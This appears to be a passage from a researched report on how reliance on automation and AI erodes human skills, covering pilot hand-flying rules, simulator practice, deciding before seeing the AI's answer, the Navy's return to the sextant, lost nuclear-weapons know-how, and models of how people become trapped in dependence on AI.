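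The rule doesn't mention the autopilot, so a pilot who flies the last two minutes by hand gets the same credit as one who flies the last twenty. It also doesn't cover anything between takeoff and landing. The copilot at the controls of Air France 447 lost control at cruising altitude. He had made 16 landings in six months, easily enough to meet the American standard if they were evenly spread.

A takeoff count may soon be even less informative. In October 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed criteria for an automated takeoff system on an Embraer passenger jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). The practice rule requires a pilot to have made the takeoff but doesn't specify how much of it she has to fly.

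### Hand flying since 2013

After finding an increase in handling errors, the FAA encouraged airlines in *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) to let pilots fly by hand when they weren't busy. It suggested doing so outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft pass only 1,000 feet above one another and airlines have to use the autopilot. That is a sensible precaution, but it means a simulator is the only place pilots can practise the hand flying the Air France crew needed.

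Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined what the alert had achieved. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Officials estimated that automation flew the plane 90% of the time, but nobody had checked this across the industry. Of nine airlines chosen at random, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed hand flying only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never encountered.

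The tests had a similar weakness. A pilot who tested other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes. They could therefore pass while showing very little of the skill they would need if the autopilot failed.

Training has improved since then. A rule that airlines had to follow by 2019 requires pilots to practise several things by hand in a simulator, including departures, arrivals, recovery from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed. But the guidance on hand-flying during ordinary flights remains voluntary. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to have pilots occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and perhaps entire flights. EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when such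 practice is safe, and notes that their policies range from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible.

Neither the FAA nor EASA sets a minimum amount of hand flying. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. The FAA is right that an arbitrary quota could lead pilots to switch off the autopilot at a bad moment just to meet it. But researchers can hardly find the right number while airlines don't record how much their pilots fly by hand. EASA advises airlines to use flight data to track how precisely their pilots fly. This would help, especially if airlines also recorded how many hours those pilots flew by hand.

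What a pilot practices also depends on which automation she switches off. If she flies by hand but leaves the flight director and moving map on, she gets no practice at navigating without the computer. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had much more trouble with that than with handling the controls.

### Practice in simulators

Simulators let people practise handling dangerous failures safely and more often than they would meet them at work. The best evidence that this improves skill comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. But that result is about learning skills, and doesn't show how well simulator sessions preserve skills that people have stopped using at work.

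Practice in a simulator can also improve people's performance there without preparing them for real emergencies. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events in two forms, one scripted as in training and one less predictable, as in a real flight. The researchers concluded that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real emergencies. Air France 447 fits this conclusion, since both copilots had rehearsed the same failure in training, where they knew it was coming.

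The FAA now warns that many of the standard exercises may not measure pilots' real skill, because pilots know them so well. It recommends adding surprises, such as asking a pilot to fly the last 20 miles to the runway by hand and by eye, without guidance from the flight director or air traffic control.

Simulator practice doesn't interrupt the real work, so it reduces output mainly by taking staff away from their jobs. One day a quarter takes up a little under 2% of a 220-day working year, and the employer also has to pay for the simulator. Practice could be cheaper at the water plant, where the operator can run the beaker test on real river water while the controller keeps dosing the town's supply, so a mistake would harm nobody.

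### Scheduled work without AI

People can also keep a skill by doing some of the real work without the machine. Unlike a simulator, this exposes them to the full variety of cases, including ones no trainer would think of. Haslbeck and Hörmann found that pilots with recent practice flew more precisely, and Tatel found that occasional practice slows the loss of accuracy. Both findings support this approach. But nobody seems to have randomly assigned experienced professionals to regular days without AI and tested them a year later.

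In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more than most employers would schedule for practice, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work is not enough by itself to maintain skill. The doctors might also have needed feedback on what they missed, or a reason to look as hard as before.

The extra time needed to practice by hand depends on how much faster people work with AI. Suppose a radiation treatment plan takes 100 minutes by hand. The table compares a rule that staff do a tenth of their plans by hand with a rule that each person does one plan by hand each week.

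| Time per plan with AI | Average time if a tenth are by hand | Increase in average time | Extra time for one plan a week by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 minutes | 86.5 minutes | 2% | 15 minutes |
| 50 minutes | 55 minutes | 10% | 50 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 90% | 90 minutes |

The top row roughly matches the 15% gain that Ehsan and colleagues reported at their cancer hospital. As AI gets faster, reserving a fixed share of the plans for people greatly slows the work compared with using AI for all of it. Practicing on one plan a week never adds more than the 100 minutes it takes to make the plan by hand. Even in the bottom row, the extra time is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether that much practice is enough.

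Gan and Gan model a company that uses an automated checker, and estimate the cost of requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With either of the two weaker checkers, the requirement adds no cost, because the company would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. The inputs are invented, but the result suggests that companies with excellent tools are most likely to resist such a requirement.

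### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People can also practise on every case if they commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommended this to stop reviewers from deferring to AI, and it might preserve skill as well.

The evidence on later unaided performance is indirect. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* cites experiments in which people learned from AI explanations that left the decision to them. When the AI recommended a decision, people decided better at the time but did not learn as much. The people who saw only explanations had to think for themselves, whereas someone who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's knows that a recommendation is coming and may not try very hard. The result for Turkish students whose AI tutor withheld answers is also only partly encouraging, because they avoided the harm of ordinary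 AI but learned no more than students who used a textbook.

The time this takes depends on how thorough the judgement is. If the water operator glances at the river and writes down a guess, she loses a few seconds but only practises guessing. If she runs the beaker test first, she practises the whole procedure but loses most of the time the controller saved her. A plant could ask for a guess on every shift and the full test once a week.

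The written doses would also give the company a continuous record of her unaided judgement at almost no extra cost. If her figures began to drift from the controller's, either she or the controller would be getting worse, and a beaker test could show which. This is harder to do in colonoscopy because the AI marks polyps live, although a doctor could examine a stretch of bowel alone and then re-examine it with the AI on.

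### How the US Navy brought back the sextant

All these methods depend on somebody still having the skill. The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse almost entirely before deciding to teach it again. For centuries, navigators had found their position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, then working through tables. Satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary, and the US Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s. In 2015 the Capital Gazette, a newspaper in Annapolis, reported that the academy had brought back brief lessons, partly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellites.

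The Navy could do this fairly easily, despite having lost much of its own expertise, because people outside it had maintained the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and international rules still required officers on merchant ships to learn it. Government astronomers still published the yearly almanac of the positions of the sun, moon and stars, and manufacturers still made sextants.

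Lessons are easier to restore than skill. An officer can learn the principle in a few hours of class, but needs practice at sea to take an accurate reading from a rolling deck. The return of the course therefore shows that the Navy could start rebuilding the skill quickly, but not how many of its officers could now cross an ocean without satellites.

### Nuclear weapons and unwritten knowledge

Rebuilding a skill is much harder when nobody outside the organisation has it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied knowledge that people have never fully written down. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said that their computer programs were only approximations. A designer needed judgement to know how far she could depart from a bomb that had already worked. Newcomers acquired this judgement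 over years, by working alongside experienced designers and seeing whether test explosions matched their predictions.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long countries took to build their first bomb. Los Alamos, the American laboratory, opened in 1943 and tested a bomb a little over two years later. Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American design, but it still took four years after the war. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and it took more than five. If documents contained everything that mattered, copying should have been much quicker than inventing. They concluded that the world would largely have uninvented nuclear weapons if governments stopped designing them and the designers died without training successors.

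The later programmes also had to build reactors and factories in countries that the war had impoverished, which weakens the comparison. A shortage of plutonium can delay a bomb even if its designers know exactly what to do. All these countries eventually succeeded, so the history is better evidence that unwritten knowledge takes years to rebuild than that people can lose it for good.

A later, simpler case is that of Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in one type of American warhead. The United States stopped making the material around 1989. When the government needed more about a decade later, it had few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had left, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers built a new plant and followed the surviving records, but the material was not right. According to Los Alamos, they eventually discovered that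 the material needed an impurity that the old process had left in and modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance.

Using surviving warheads and some documents, the engineers recovered the process after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. They could also analyse what they made and find out that it was wrong. Being able to check the result probably matters as much as having teachers. If water treatment operators all forgot the beaker test, they would be in a better position than the weapons designers, because a beginner with a manual can see within an hour whether the water has cleared. Relearning how to handle a rare flood would be much harder, since she might wait years to find out whether she was right.

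People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. This doesn't help a trade whose last practitioners have retired, because its recruits are learning for the first time. Even a firm that still has people to retrain keeps losing skill until the training takes effect, so Gan and Gan's company needs a reserve of 1.372 times its requirement before the checker fails.

Outsiders also cannot restore knowledge that exists only inside one firm. Catrinescu's examples include the quirks of a firm's old systems and the reasons for a decision made years ago. In Catrinescu's model, a firm can keep producing its own experts only if it deliberately gives junior staff work that the AI does not cover and makes them answerable for the results. Otherwise, by 2035 to 2050, the firm's capacity for work the AI does not cover falls by between 41% and 79%. Its output falls by at most 9%, so much of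 the damage never appears in the accounts.

### Dependence that outlasts its cause

Even when experts remain, other people may not go back to working as experts do. Lambiotte uses a model in which people copy successful colleagues to show how this could happen.

Everyone in the model works either alone or with AI. Someone who works alone earns an amount equal to her skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Everyone who uses AI earns the same amount, b. Skill rises towards 1 with unaided practice and fades towards 0 with AI use. Each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague from time to time, about once a week in Lambiotte's illustration. If one works alone and the other uses AI, the person looking may switch to the colleague's way of working, and is more likely to if the colleague earns more.

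An AI user can copy an expert colleague's way of working but not the colleague's skill. A user who starts imitating an expert earning 1 will at first earn only what her own faded skill is worth. Because she then looks unsuccessful, few people copy her and she is likely to give up. As more people use AI, fewer skilled people are left for anyone to imitate.

Suppose b is 0.6, so AI is worth less than an expert and nearly everyone works alone. Then a price cut doubles b to 1.2, and people begin to switch to AI. After ten weeks with AI, a former expert's skill has dropped to about 0.14. If the price goes back up and b returns to 0.6, she would earn 1 in the long run by working alone, but only 0.14 at first, and she would need nearly four weeks of practice to match the AI users. If she compares herself with an AI user when she starts working alone, she has a 69% chance of switching back to AI,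 while an AI user who compares himself with her has only a 31% chance of switching to working alone.

Lambiotte simulated this with 10,000 people, a few of whom switched at random. When b stayed high for 15 weeks, the population went back to working alone in all 20 runs. When b stayed high for 16 weeks, the population remained dependent on AI in 30% of the runs, and when it stayed high for 17 weeks, in all of them. More than half the people were still using AI 400 weeks later, although almost everyone could have earned more by relearning the old skill.

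The faster people lose skill, the shorter the price cut needed to trap them. The critical length falls from 37 weeks when skill fades at a quarter of the usual speed to 11 weeks when it fades at four times the usual speed. Whether people can return to unaided work, however, depends on how fast they relearn. Without random switching, b has to drop below 0.32 before a few people who return can win over the rest. If people relearn twice as fast, b only has to drop below 0.49. Helping people relearn would therefore make return easier, while slowing the loss of skill would mainly delay the point at which they become trapped.

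Recovery also depends on who has the remaining skill. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. The population went back to unaided work when a large share of the people still working without AI were skilled, but everyone ended up using AI when fewer of them were skilled and AI users held more of the total skill. In that example, skill counted about three times as much in someone who still worked without AI as in someone who used it. A survey of average skill could therefore fail to show whether a trade could recover.

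### How far to trust the models

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the 17 weeks are not a forecast. In the illustration, people lose half their skill in about three and a half weeks, whereas Tatel's estimate for accuracy was about six and a half months. If everything in the model happened that much more slowly, with people reconsidering their use of AI every eight weeks or so, the temporary advantage would have to last about two and a half years.

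The people in the model are also identical, equally likely to meet, and unable to look ahead. A real worker might accept a poor month because she knew she would do better later. An employer could keep paying her during that month, or a regulator could require her to go through it. The model also leaves out teachers, who were essential to the Navy's recovery.

The story also depends on AI becoming less attractive again. AI systems are improving quickly, so b may stay above 1, in which case people in the model lose nothing by remaining dependent. Being able to go back to working without AI matters if a supplier raises its prices, a government restricts access, or users discover a serious flaw. It also matters if people want to judge the machine's work for themselves, which has no value in the model.

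Related models give similar results. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce similar things. Adoption jumps when AI's benefit rises to about 0.93, but people don't abandon AI until the benefit falls to about 0.33. More varied AI output makes it harder for people to go back to working without AI, because sameness is one reason they do.

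Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, find the same kind of trap in a model of one person with nobody to copy. She delegates more tasks whenever the AI performs better than she does, so she practises less and falls further behind. In one example, the AI's skill is 0.5 and hers is 0.2. If she starts by delegating more than about 7% of her tasks, she ends up delegating all of them, but if she starts below that, she becomes an expert. Better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to full delegation. Anyone in the model who goes back to practising recovers, so fading skill alone would not keep her in the trap.

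A strict enough practice rule could therefore end her dependence on the AI. With the same settings, Huang and Vishnoi's equations imply that if a rule kept her from delegating more than a third of her tasks, her skill would eventually overtake the AI's, and she would then choose to delegate less. With a limit of one half, her skill would settle at 0.33, and she would keep delegating as much as the rule allowed.
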